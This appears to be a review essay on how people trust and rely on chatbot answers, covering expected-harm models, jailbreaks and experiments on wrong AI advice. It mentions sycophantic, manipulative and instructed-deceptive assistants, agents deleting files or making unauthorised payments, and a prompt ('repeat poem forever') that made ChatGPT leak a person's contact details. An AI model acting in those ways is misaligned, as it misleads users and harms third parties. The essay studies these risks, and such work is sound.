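# User trust, reliance and the harm from chatbot errors and jailbreaks

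## Wrong answers, jailbreaks, trust and reliance: the basic terms

Researchers who work on trust and reliance study whether people believe what a chatbot tells them and whether they act on it. This matters for safety because a wrong answer usually does harm only when somebody follows it. Suppose a nurse on a children's ward asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give, and it gives a dose ten times too high. A nurse who finds the figure odd and looks it up loses two minutes, but one who measures out that dose puts a child in danger. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that an unreliable system can cause harm only so far as it gets people to adopt its conclusions or act on its advice.

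### Chatbots, errors and safeguards

A chatbot is a program that people talk to in ordinary language. Current ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a statistical model trained on a huge amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model generates an answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation. Further training, much of it based on people's ratings of sample answers, trains the model to answer questions and follow instructions instead of just continuing text. Many chatbots now also search the web before they reply.

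This way of writing is why the errors are fluent. A likely sentence can be false, and a model trained on little text about a question will still produce a well-formed answer to it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) attributes these plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, to the generative nature of the models and adds that web search has not eliminated them. People who are guessing tend to hesitate or hedge. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model often states an invented fact as confidently as a real one, so the reader loses a cue that works fairly well with people. Training may add to the problem, since raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. It can also strengthen sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user or flatter them.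 Better models make fewer mistakes, but Ibrahim and colleagues expect the remaining ones to be harder to spot because everything around them is convincing.

A model error is a false, incomplete or unsuitable answer that nobody intended. For example, the correct adult dose of a medicine is an unsuitable answer if the user asked about a toddler.

Developers also try to stop their models from giving some answers, such as instructions for making a weapon. Their safeguards include training the model to refuse, adding instructions before each conversation, and filtering requests and replies. A jailbreak is any way of getting a model to give an answer its developer has tried to block, whether through the wording of a request, the context around it or retraining of the model itself. A jailbreak doesn't make the answer true, so it can contain the same fluent mistakes as any other answer.

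### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Researchers distinguish trusting a chatbot from relying on it, though the two mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. They mostly follow Lee and See's (2004) review of how people deal with autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as copying the chatbot's answer into a report or taking a pill it recommended. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by observing what they do.

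Lee and See borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. Trust is an attitude, and other factors can affect the later steps. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it. The opposite case, relying on something without trusting it, matters more for chatbots. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Being tired or having no one else to ask could presumably also lead people to rely on advice they don't trust.

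People's stated trust in an AI is only loosely linked to how often they follow its advice. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Jones and colleagues found a starker gap when they instructed an AI assistant to argue for the wrong answer in four consecutive conversations and showed participants the correct answer after each one. Participants then rated the assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. Yet in a fifth conversation, where it disagreed with them on a question they felt unsure about, they took its side 61% of the time. Low confidence in their own answer probably explains much of this, but people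 who turn to a chatbot are usually unsure too. A survey in which people say they distrust chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they ignore chatbots' advice.

### When reliance is appropriate

Whether reliance is a good thing depends on the answer, which gives four cases.

| | The person accepts the answer | The person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
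| **The answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance and underreliance can do different amounts of damage, so expected harm depends on the size of the damage as well as on how often people go wrong. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats overreliance as the worse failure in patient care, because caution is usually safe there and a confident mistake is not. That is true for the nurse with the wrong dose, but not in every case. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, leading to preventable deaths. Ignoring correct advice to call an ambulance carries the same risk.

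The table assumes that somebody knows which answers are right, but the person asking often cannot tell. Schemmer and colleagues discuss the extreme case, in which a system's errors follow no pattern a human could detect. If the system is better on average than the person, the most accurate policy is to accept everything it produces, so a person acting reasonably will overrely on every error. Appropriate reliance in the strict sense requires that people have some way to catch errors, through their own knowledge or by checking elsewhere. Schemmer and colleagues also propose a test for a series of decisions, in which reliance is appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

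### How experimenters measure reliance

Most experiments use the judge-advisor system, a procedure psychologists developed to study advice between people. In its current form, used in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a participant answers a question and states how confident they are, then sees the AI's advice, then answers again. Without the first answer, an experimenter could not tell whether the advice had any effect on a participant who agrees with the chatbot.

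Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 70 end up agreeing with the chatbot, an agreement rate of 70%. If 50 of those 70 had already given that answer before they saw the advice, only 20 switched. That is 20% of everyone, or 40% of the 50 who disagreed at first, so two studies with identical behaviour can report different figures depending on which group they divide by.

For numerical questions the standard measure is weight on advice:

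weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a participant first estimates 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 55. The weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, so the participant moved three quarters of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that when the adviser is one randomly chosen person, the most accurate policy is generally to split the difference, a weight of 0.5, but people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way. A more accurate adviser warrants a higher weight. The weight alone cannot show overreliance, because 0.75 is sensible if the true value is 58 but a serious mistake if it is 41.

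Schemmer and colleagues therefore use two separate measures. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, they measure how often the person switches to the right answer. When the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, they measure how often the person keeps the original answer. They leave out every case where the AI merely confirms the first answer. This matters for blame, because a physician who abandons a correct cancer diagnosis on an AI's advice differs from one who would have missed the cancer anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found them split about evenly between this narrower definition and an older one that counts any acceptance of a wrong answer as overreliance, even if the person was wrong from the start. The older definition has some merit, since false confirmation can itself do harm. *Right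 Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

These methods fit chatbots imperfectly. In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were lay people or paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. The design also requires people to give their own answer first, whereas many people consult a chatbot because they don't have one yet. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a real conversation runs over many turns, that a reply may be only partly right, and that a question about a marriage or a career has no correct answer to score against. They suggest looking at outcomes instead, sometimes weeks later, to see whether the person got what they needed.

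### From ELIZA to algorithm appreciation

People have worried about misplaced trust in talking programs since the first ones appeared. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's own phrases into questions. He was disturbed to find people confiding in it, including a secretary who had watched him work on it for months but still asked him to leave the room. Trust that arises because a program seems like a person is called anthropomorphic trust. Engineers found a related problem on ships and in cockpits and named it automation bias, a tendency to defer to an automated system and neglect other evidence. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Research on forecasting seemed to show the opposite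 tendency. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistake. Four years later Logg and colleagues reported a preference for advice from algorithms, which they called algorithm appreciation. They asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph and gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who believed the figure came from an algorithm gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who believed it came from other people.

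Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues showed what happens after people see an algorithm err, but as Logg and colleagues point out, participants in that study's control groups chose the algorithm more often than the human. Appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced professionals also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. These results suggest that people trust a machine at first and lose that trust once they notice a failure, which is difficult to do with a fluent chatbot.

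### Who can be hurt

Most commonly, a user wants a correct answer, gets a wrong one and believes it. This may harm the user or, as with the nurse, someone in the user's care.

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot can also be harmed by its answer. For example, someone might coax it into giving advice on a dangerous combination of drugs and then follow that advice. If the advice is false, this is ordinary overreliance, though the user may have less excuse. But accurate advice can also injure the user, and the table of right and wrong answers doesn't cover that case.

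When a malicious asker uses a jailbreak to harm a third party, for example through a fraud or a weapon, the asker has to rely on the answer. The victim never sees it and need not believe anything. A mistake in the instructions, or the asker's doubts about them, may therefore protect the victim. Two more terms apply to this case. Actionability is how far an answer gives steps that a person could carry out. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other sources. Instructions can be perfectly actionable and offer no uplift if the same steps are in a library book.

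The remaining victim is a user whose chatbot someone else has set up to mislead them, such as a customer whose shopping assistant steers them towards products that suit the seller. This user has broken no rules, and the conversation looks ordinary to them. Jones and colleagues found that even participants who had learned to rely less on a misleading assistant were unsure whether its false claims came from malicious instructions or ordinary error. A user who mistakes deliberate deception for an ordinary error may correct that one answer and keep using the chatbot.

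## How harm depends on belief and action: the theory

A wrong answer leads to an injury only if several things happen, and any of them may not. In the earlier example of the nurse and the wrong dose, the chatbot has to produce the figure, and the nurse has to notice it, which isn't certain if it comes in the fourth paragraph of a long reply. The nurse then has to believe it and give the dose without looking it up. Finally, the dose has to hurt the child, which depends on the drug. A tenfold overdose of morphine can kill, though the same error with vitamin C may do little.

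Believing an answer and failing to check it are separate steps. A nurse who believes a chatbot's answer may still look it up because the ward requires it. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people with a strong general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while less trusting people caught 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

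Suppose users read 90% of a chatbot's wrong answers, believe 80% of the ones they read, leave 60% of those unchecked and act on 70% of what remains. They then act on about 30% of all the wrong answers without checking them (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.3). No single step stops more than 40% of the errors that reach it, but together the four steps stop about 70%.

### Expected harm

The whole chain fits into one product:

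expected harm = number of answers × chance that an answer is harmful × chance that somebody acts on it unchecked × severity

Severity is the average damage when somebody does act. The EU's AI Act uses a shorter version of the same idea, defining risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply three terms: how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. They estimate each term as a range and run simulations, which give a spread of outcomes instead of one average. The spread matters because one death and ten thousand small annoyances could have the same expected harm.

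Whether an answer is harmful depends on the reader as well as the text. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give the example of an AI that persuades people to track calories, which could help one user reach a healthy weight but harm another who is already underweight.

### How fewer errors can lead to more harm

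Two hypothetical chatbots each give a million answers. The older one is wrong 10% of the time, and its users are wary. The newer one is wrong 4% of the time, and its users have come to trust it. In this simplified example, each chatbot's users are as likely to act on a wrong answer as on a right one, and every error is equally severe.

| | Older chatbot | Newer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100,000 | 40,000 |
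| Share of answers that users act on unchecked | 30% | 80% |
| **Wrong answers acted on** | **30,000** | **32,000** |
| Right answers | 900,000 | 960,000 |
| **Right answers acted on** | **270,000** | **768,000** |

The newer chatbot makes 60% fewer errors than the older one but leads to 2,000 more harmful acts. If users acted on 75% of its 40,000 errors, it would lead to 30,000 harmful acts, the same number as the older chatbot. It does less harm only if users act on a smaller share.

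These percentages are invented, but there is reason to expect people to check less as errors become rarer, because checking takes effort and finds fewer errors. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this formally with a recruiter deciding whether to hire a candidate. The recruiter sees a machine's recommendation and can either follow it or find out for certain whether the candidate is good, at a cost C. A correct decision is worth 1, so checking always yields 1 − C and is worthwhile only when the chance that the machine is wrong is greater than C.

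In a simplified version, let C be 0.1. A recruiter whose machine is wrong 12% of the time checks every recommendation and makes no mistakes. With a machine that is wrong 8% of the time, the same recruiter stops checking and makes mistakes in 8% of cases. This is sensible for the recruiter, whose expected payoff rises from 0.90 to 0.92. It is less reassuring when the mistakes harm someone else, as they harm the child when the nurse saves two minutes by not checking.

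Dell'Acqua assumes perfect checking to keep the mathematics simple, but a more precise machine can still lead to worse decisions when checking catches only some errors. A very precise machine does better than a person working alone. Dell'Acqua also ran a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed 44 CVs each. Those with the better AI put in less time and effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. The recruiters knew how good their AI was, whereas chatbot users usually have to guess.

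*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) gives the opposite result. It simulates 400 users who repeatedly choose between solving a problem alone, accepting an AI's answer and checking it. It measures overreliance by how often they accept faulty answers unchecked, counting a partly right answer as half a fault. On hard problems, overreliance was 0.28 with a poor AI and 0.12 with a good one, so the fall in errors outweighed the rise in trust. Which effect is larger in real life depends on how steeply checking falls as accuracy improves. Neither Dell'Acqua's theorem nor Biswas's simulation can show this, because Dell'Acqua and Biswas chose their assumptions instead of measuring them in chatbot users.

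### Why the factors move together

The product gives the right total only if the 30% or 80% is the share of *wrong* answers that people act on. Researchers often know only the share of all answers, which can give the wrong total because people may rely on a chatbot most where it is most often wrong. Suppose half of the older chatbot's million answers are to easy questions, where it is wrong 2% of the time and users act on 20% of answers without checking. The other half are to hard questions, where it is wrong 18% of the time and users, unable to work out the answer themselves, act on 40%. The averages are still 10% and 30%, which give 30,000 harmful acts. The true number is 38,000, with 2,000 from the easy questions and 36,000 from the hard ones. Severity may have the opposite effect, since people have more reason to check an answer about chemotherapy than one about a film.

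Past reliance also affects later checking. In Biswas's simulation, users learn how accurate the AI is only when they check it. If they accept an answer unchecked, they tend to overestimate the AI's accuracy, so people who stop checking also stop getting the evidence that they should start again. Biswas then made users more willing to accept answers when they saw their neighbours doing so. At the strongest setting, the share of decisions in which users checked an answer fell from 29% to 0.2%, and overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52, although the AI's accuracy hadn't changed. The harm a chatbot does in a particular office or hospital therefore depends on the habits of the people there as well as on its error rate.

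People can lose the ability to check as well as the willingness. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) cites older research in which operators monitored reliable automation less, and higher levels of automation left them less able to understand what the system was doing or step in. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem as an irony of automation, in which operators get less practice at handling failures as machines become more capable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same is happening to people who supervise AI systems. If they are right, some people who do check will miss errors they would once have caught.

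### The benefits of the same trust

A fair comparison also counts the right answers that users act on. In the worked example, the newer chatbot's users act on 768,000 right answers, compared with 270,000 for the older one. That is 498,000 more right answers acted on and 2,000 more harmful acts, or 249 extra right answers for each extra harmful act. The newer chatbot is clearly better if a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes an hour, but it may be worse if wrong answers sometimes kill people and right ones save only a little time.

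The ratio also depends on what people do with the answers they don't act on at once. If the older chatbot's users ignore them, they lose the benefit of 630,000 right answers. If both groups instead check those answers and use the ones that prove right, the older chatbot's users use 900,000 right answers and the newer one's use 960,000. The gain from trust is then mostly the time saved on half a million checks, which is substantial but a weaker reason to accept additional injuries.

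A fair comparison also includes what people would have done without a chatbot. Someone who would otherwise have guessed, or followed a bad tip from a friend, may be no worse off for following a bad tip from a chatbot. Rejecting right answers can also harm people, and Yazan and colleagues say researchers have studied this too little. Frightening people away from chatbots could reduce the 32,000 harmful acts and still leave people worse off overall.

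### Matching trust to reliability

More trust is therefore not good or bad in itself. Lee and See argue that trust should match what a machine can do, and they describe mismatches in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely the level of trust corresponds to the machine's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, which can lead people to misuse the machine, and trust that falls short is distrust, which can lead them to leave a useful machine idle. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone whose trust has poor resolution trusts an excellent system only slightly more than a mediocre one. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole.

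Specificity matters a great deal for chatbots because a single program answers questions about grammar, tax and heart medicine in the same tone. The newer chatbot makes 40,000 errors in a million answers. If its users check 200,000 answers at random and spot every error in them, they catch 8,000 errors and act on the other 32,000. If they instead know which fifth of the questions are the riskiest, and three quarters of the errors are there, the same number of checks catches 30,000 errors and leaves 10,000. The users trust the chatbot just as often and do no extra work, but they cause less than a third of the harm.

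Lee and See also explain that people base their trust on how well a machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. Chatbot users can't easily judge any of these. They rarely find out whether an answer was right, and they can't follow how the model produced it. They may know what the developer intended, but that is little help if someone else has given the chatbot hidden instructions or retrained it.

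### When a correct answer does the harm

In the cases so far, a correct answer benefits everyone. But when someone jailbreaks a chatbot to attack another person, a correct answer usually leads to more harm than a wrong one.

| | Acts on a right answer | Acts on a wrong answer | Checks before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone seeking advice** | Usually benefits | May come to harm | Safer |
| **Someone planning an attack** | May harm the victim | Often fails | More dangerous |

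To estimate the harm from attacks, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that the steps of the attack succeed, and the damage from each success. They first estimate these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI, then ask how far AI raises them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes how this method was applied to cyberattacks to look for an increase in all four. An attacker's trust in a chatbot probably affects the number of attempts most directly, because someone who believes the instructions may try an attack that would otherwise seem hopeless. Errors in those instructions then lower the chance that the attempt works.

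Errors matter more when a plan has many steps. Suppose an attack takes ten necessary steps, and the chatbot has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attacker who can catch and fix half of the errors raises the chance to 95% for each step and to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for the whole plan. So checking protects someone looking for advice but also helps an attacker. A more accurate model helps the attacker too, because at 99% per step the whole plan has about a 90% chance of being right.

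The 35% figure overstates the protection from errors. Errors may cluster, so that a model that understands the task gets every step right and one that doesn't gets many wrong. With 90% accuracy per step, clustering can only raise the chance of a flawless plan. Attackers can also try again. Three independent plans, each with a 35% chance of being flawless, give a 72% chance that at least one is. Failed attempts cost money and may attract the police, and an attacker may not know which step went wrong. But wrong instructions can also cause harm, such as an explosion in a block of flats.

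### Harm that needs no belief

Jones and colleagues hold that an AI system does harm only through the people it persuades. They cite El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, who list six mechanisms by which a chatbot can persuade: building trust and rapport, seeming human, tailoring messages to the user, deceiving, using manipulative tactics such as fearmongering, and changing how choices appear, for example by mentioning a high price first so that the next one looks cheap. These mechanisms help explain why someone might act on an answer that the evidence doesn't support.

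But El-Sayed and colleagues' own account complicates the thesis. They distinguish outcome harms, which come from what a persuaded person goes on to do, from process harms, which come from the manipulation itself. On many philosophical accounts, a chatbot that frightens someone into a decision has wronged that person by bypassing their judgment, even if the decision turns out well. The expected-harm product leaves out this wrong because nobody has suffered a bad result. Outcome harms can also occur without a falsehood. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded by good arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal, who has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. They also point out that persuasion can work through small steps over a long conversation. Each answer may then be harmless on its own, so a count of harmful answers could miss the harm.

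In all of these cases somebody is persuaded, but software can act without anyone believing anything. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as sorting files or paying bills. Mitchell and colleagues list reported dangers such as deleting files without notice, making unauthorised payments and exposing private data, and note that agents work faster than people can meaningfully review. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer and do damage after an innocent request. It grades the damage from 0 (such as a harmless formatting error) to 100 (such as deleting critical files). When an agent acts on every output without asking, the chance that an error is acted on unchecked is effectively 1.

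Trust still matters here, as a defender of the thesis could point out, because a person had to trust the agent enough to give it access to the files. But that person trusted the whole system before the harmful output existed, so they had no particular answer to doubt. Even when an agent asks for permission, Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people click through so many requests that they stop reading them. An approval is then weak evidence that anyone believed the step was safe.

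Other harms don't depend on trust. Many chatbots can make pictures, and a fake sexual image can humiliate the person it depicts even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. The AI Act's definition of a deep fake covers only content that would falsely appear authentic, so an obviously fake image could fall outside the definition and still do this damage. An insult can hurt a reader who doesn't believe it, and a graphic description can distress someone who never acts on it. Privacy violations don't require trust either. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a conversation in which a user told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever and it eventually printed a real person's contact details. That person lost control of their data without taking part in the conversation.

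Finally, people may believe text from a chatbot without choosing to consult one. A fraudster can use a jailbroken model to write letters that seem to come from a bank. The fraudster knows the letters are false, and the victims trust the bank. The loss still depends on human judgment, as Jones and colleagues' thesis requires, but not on trust in chatbots. A warning on the chatbot's screen doesn't protect victims who have never used a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues also separated such scams from overreliance when they used a language model to sort reports of AI incidents. They told it to exclude scams that deceived people with AI-generated content and to count only cases where people had relied too much on an AI.

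## Laboratory tests of whether people accept wrong answers

In ordinary life, researchers can't easily observe what share of a chatbot's wrong answers people act on without checking, because nobody records which answers were wrong. In experiments, they ask questions with known answers and decide in advance whether the chatbot will get them right. They can then compare people who saw a wrong answer with people who saw a right one or had no chatbot.

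### Trick questions and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,372 people. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone, while others had a chatbot next to the questions that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some of each person's questions and wrong on others.

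Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The 12.9-point gap measures how well they told right advice from wrong, and would be 0 for someone who accepted everything and 100 for a perfect judge. People who used the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, even when it had misled them.

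Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when a person stops working out an answer and adopts the machine's as their own. They distinguish it from handing a limited task to a tool, as people do with a calculator. Their main evidence is that participants' accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's. Compared with people working alone, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. But people who thought over the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing would produce much the same results, so the figures are stronger evidence that people followed bad advice than that they had stopped thinking.

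The same two figures may explain why people keep consulting chatbots. If a chatbot is right a share *p* of the time, access to it changes accuracy by an average of 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points, which is positive when *p* is above 37.5%. On puzzles this hard, even a mediocre chatbot would have raised average accuracy if people had followed it just as readily.

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave put participants under time pressure. Correct answers from the chatbot made up for some of the accuracy that people lose when they hurry, and wrong answers lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. In the third, they paid participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had got it right. This somewhat reduced participants' surrender to the chatbot, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it cannot show which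 made the difference.

Participants surrendered more if they trusted AI more, had less need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) or scored lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). The result for trust conflicts with the older experiment that Lee and See described, in which people inclined to trust automation caught more of its failures. This may be because an operator watching a machine can see it fail, whereas a wrong answer to a puzzle looks like a right one.

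### The disappearing "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The main measure was whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. For a nurse with an unfamiliar drug, "I don't know" may be the safest conclusion.

Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details online, so language models have little text to learn them from, and the model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model had failed to reply to about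 a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with replies recorded earlier. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people who could consult the model declined 3%.

The other three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Each cell below gives the share of questions for people without AI, then for people with it.

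| | "I don't know", no money at stake | "I don't know", money at stake | Correct, no money at stake | Correct, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 2** | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 33% → 17% |
| **Study 3** (reminder of the payment at every question) | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% | 28% → 11% | 27% → 16% |
| **Study 4** (advice appeared without a request) | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% | 27% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

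With no money at stake, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time across the three studies, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. Those with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the model's suggestions must have displaced some correct answers people would otherwise have given. In Study 2, participants' average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports these confidence figures alongside the fall from 44% to 3%, but the two results come from different groups of people. In the group whose confidence Marcoccia and colleagues measured, only 17% of the answers without AI were "I don't know", possibly because asking people to rate their confidence encourages them to guess.

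When no money was at stake, participants had nothing to lose by entering the chatbot's suggestion. People without AI also had nothing to lose by answering and often declined, but they would have had to make up an answer. Payment makes the test stricter, because answering then makes sense only for someone who is at least 50% sure. In Study 3, participants with both AI and money at stake were right on 16% of the questions, declined 8% and were wrong on the remaining 76%. They lost an average of 6 cents a question, or 36 cents over six questions, while people working alone lost half a cent a question, or 3 cents in total. Basic pay was 30 pence.

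Payment did make people more careful. In Study 3 they consulted the model on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%. Payment also made "I don't know" answers slightly more common, by similar amounts with and without AI, though in Study 2 the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would bring these answers back and that AI would blunt the effect. In Study 4 the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do above many search results, and the drop was as large as when people had to ask.

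Capraro told IBM Think that this looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether", since people usually move only part of the way towards another person's advice. The comparison is a little unfair, because many participants had probably never seen the film and had no estimate of their own to average with the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. People may have trusted the model, felt that a ready answer made it easier to commit themselves, or mistaken a fluent reply for knowledge.

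### Whether people learn from a chatbot's mistakes

A single quiz shows how people treat a chatbot they know little about. Regular users can learn how good their chatbot is, and Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether they do. The first used the consistently wrong assistant mentioned earlier.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. In the first two experiments they got 49% right, about the same as chance. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each and answered again. The instructions warned them that the assistant might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant,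 to test how much its earlier record mattered.

**Experiment 1** had 123 students, who learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded 95% of them, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. Some would have switched answers anyway, because the fifth question was one on which the participant felt especially unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − confidence) / 2, which gives about 40% at the average confidence of 21%. The unhelpful assistant's rate was roughly 20 points above that baseline. False arguments worked about as well as true ones. On the fifth question, participants' accuracy went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after, while their confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

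**Experiment 2** repeated this with 128 students who were never told the correct answers. The helpful assistant now persuaded 90%, the mixed one 88%, and the unhelpful one 89%, even though it had given four wrong answers in a row.

**Experiment 3** was a harder test, in which Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. For the fifth conversation, they chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the students had a conversation with it as before, and the rest saw only a one-line hint that called the wrong answer correct and gave no reasons. The table shows the share who gave up their correct answer.

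| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, with feedback** | 67% | 21% |
| **Conversation, no feedback** | 38% | 48% |
| **Hint, with feedback** | 25% | 6% |
| **Hint, no feedback** | 19% | 16% |

By the same formula, fewer than 3% would have switched by chance. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant did slightly better than the helpful one (48% against 38%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Conversations persuaded far more people than hints did (42% against 17% overall), so the arguments mattered as well as the verdict. But the effect of a good record was not reliably larger in conversation than with hints. People seem to have treated the record much as they would a weather forecaster's, without needing any rapport with the assistant.

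The worrying result is in the top left cell, where two thirds of students who were almost certain of a correct answer gave it up because an assistant with four confirmed successes argued against it. Without the confirmation, 38% gave it up. Students therefore learned from feedback to trust a good assistant as well as to distrust a bad one, and an assistant's well-earned reputation made its next error more persuasive. A more accurate chatbot could do more harm per error in this way.

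**Experiment 4** compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five conversations, the AI's assigned answer prevailed 83% of the time and the human advisers' 65%. In the first conversation, before any adviser had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%.

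The instructions just said "an advisor", so this isn't evidence that people prefer advice labelled as AI. Most people talking to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI, while those talking to a human were about evenly split between guessing human and AI. The human advisers were amateurs who often knew no more than the person they were advising, and their typical message was a quarter as long as the model's. An experienced physics teacher might have done much better. A good record helped only the AI. In the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers' poor explanations may have kept them from getting credit for being right.

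Across the pooled experiments, true arguments from an AI adviser had an advantage over false ones only with people who were already sure of themselves. For someone 50% confident, a true argument was about one point more likely to succeed than a false one. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points. This gives some protection to people who know a subject, but confidence is a poor guide to knowledge. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. People high in need for cognition resisted better than others, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but people who rated themselves as experts in a field did not.

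### An assistant that turned deceptive

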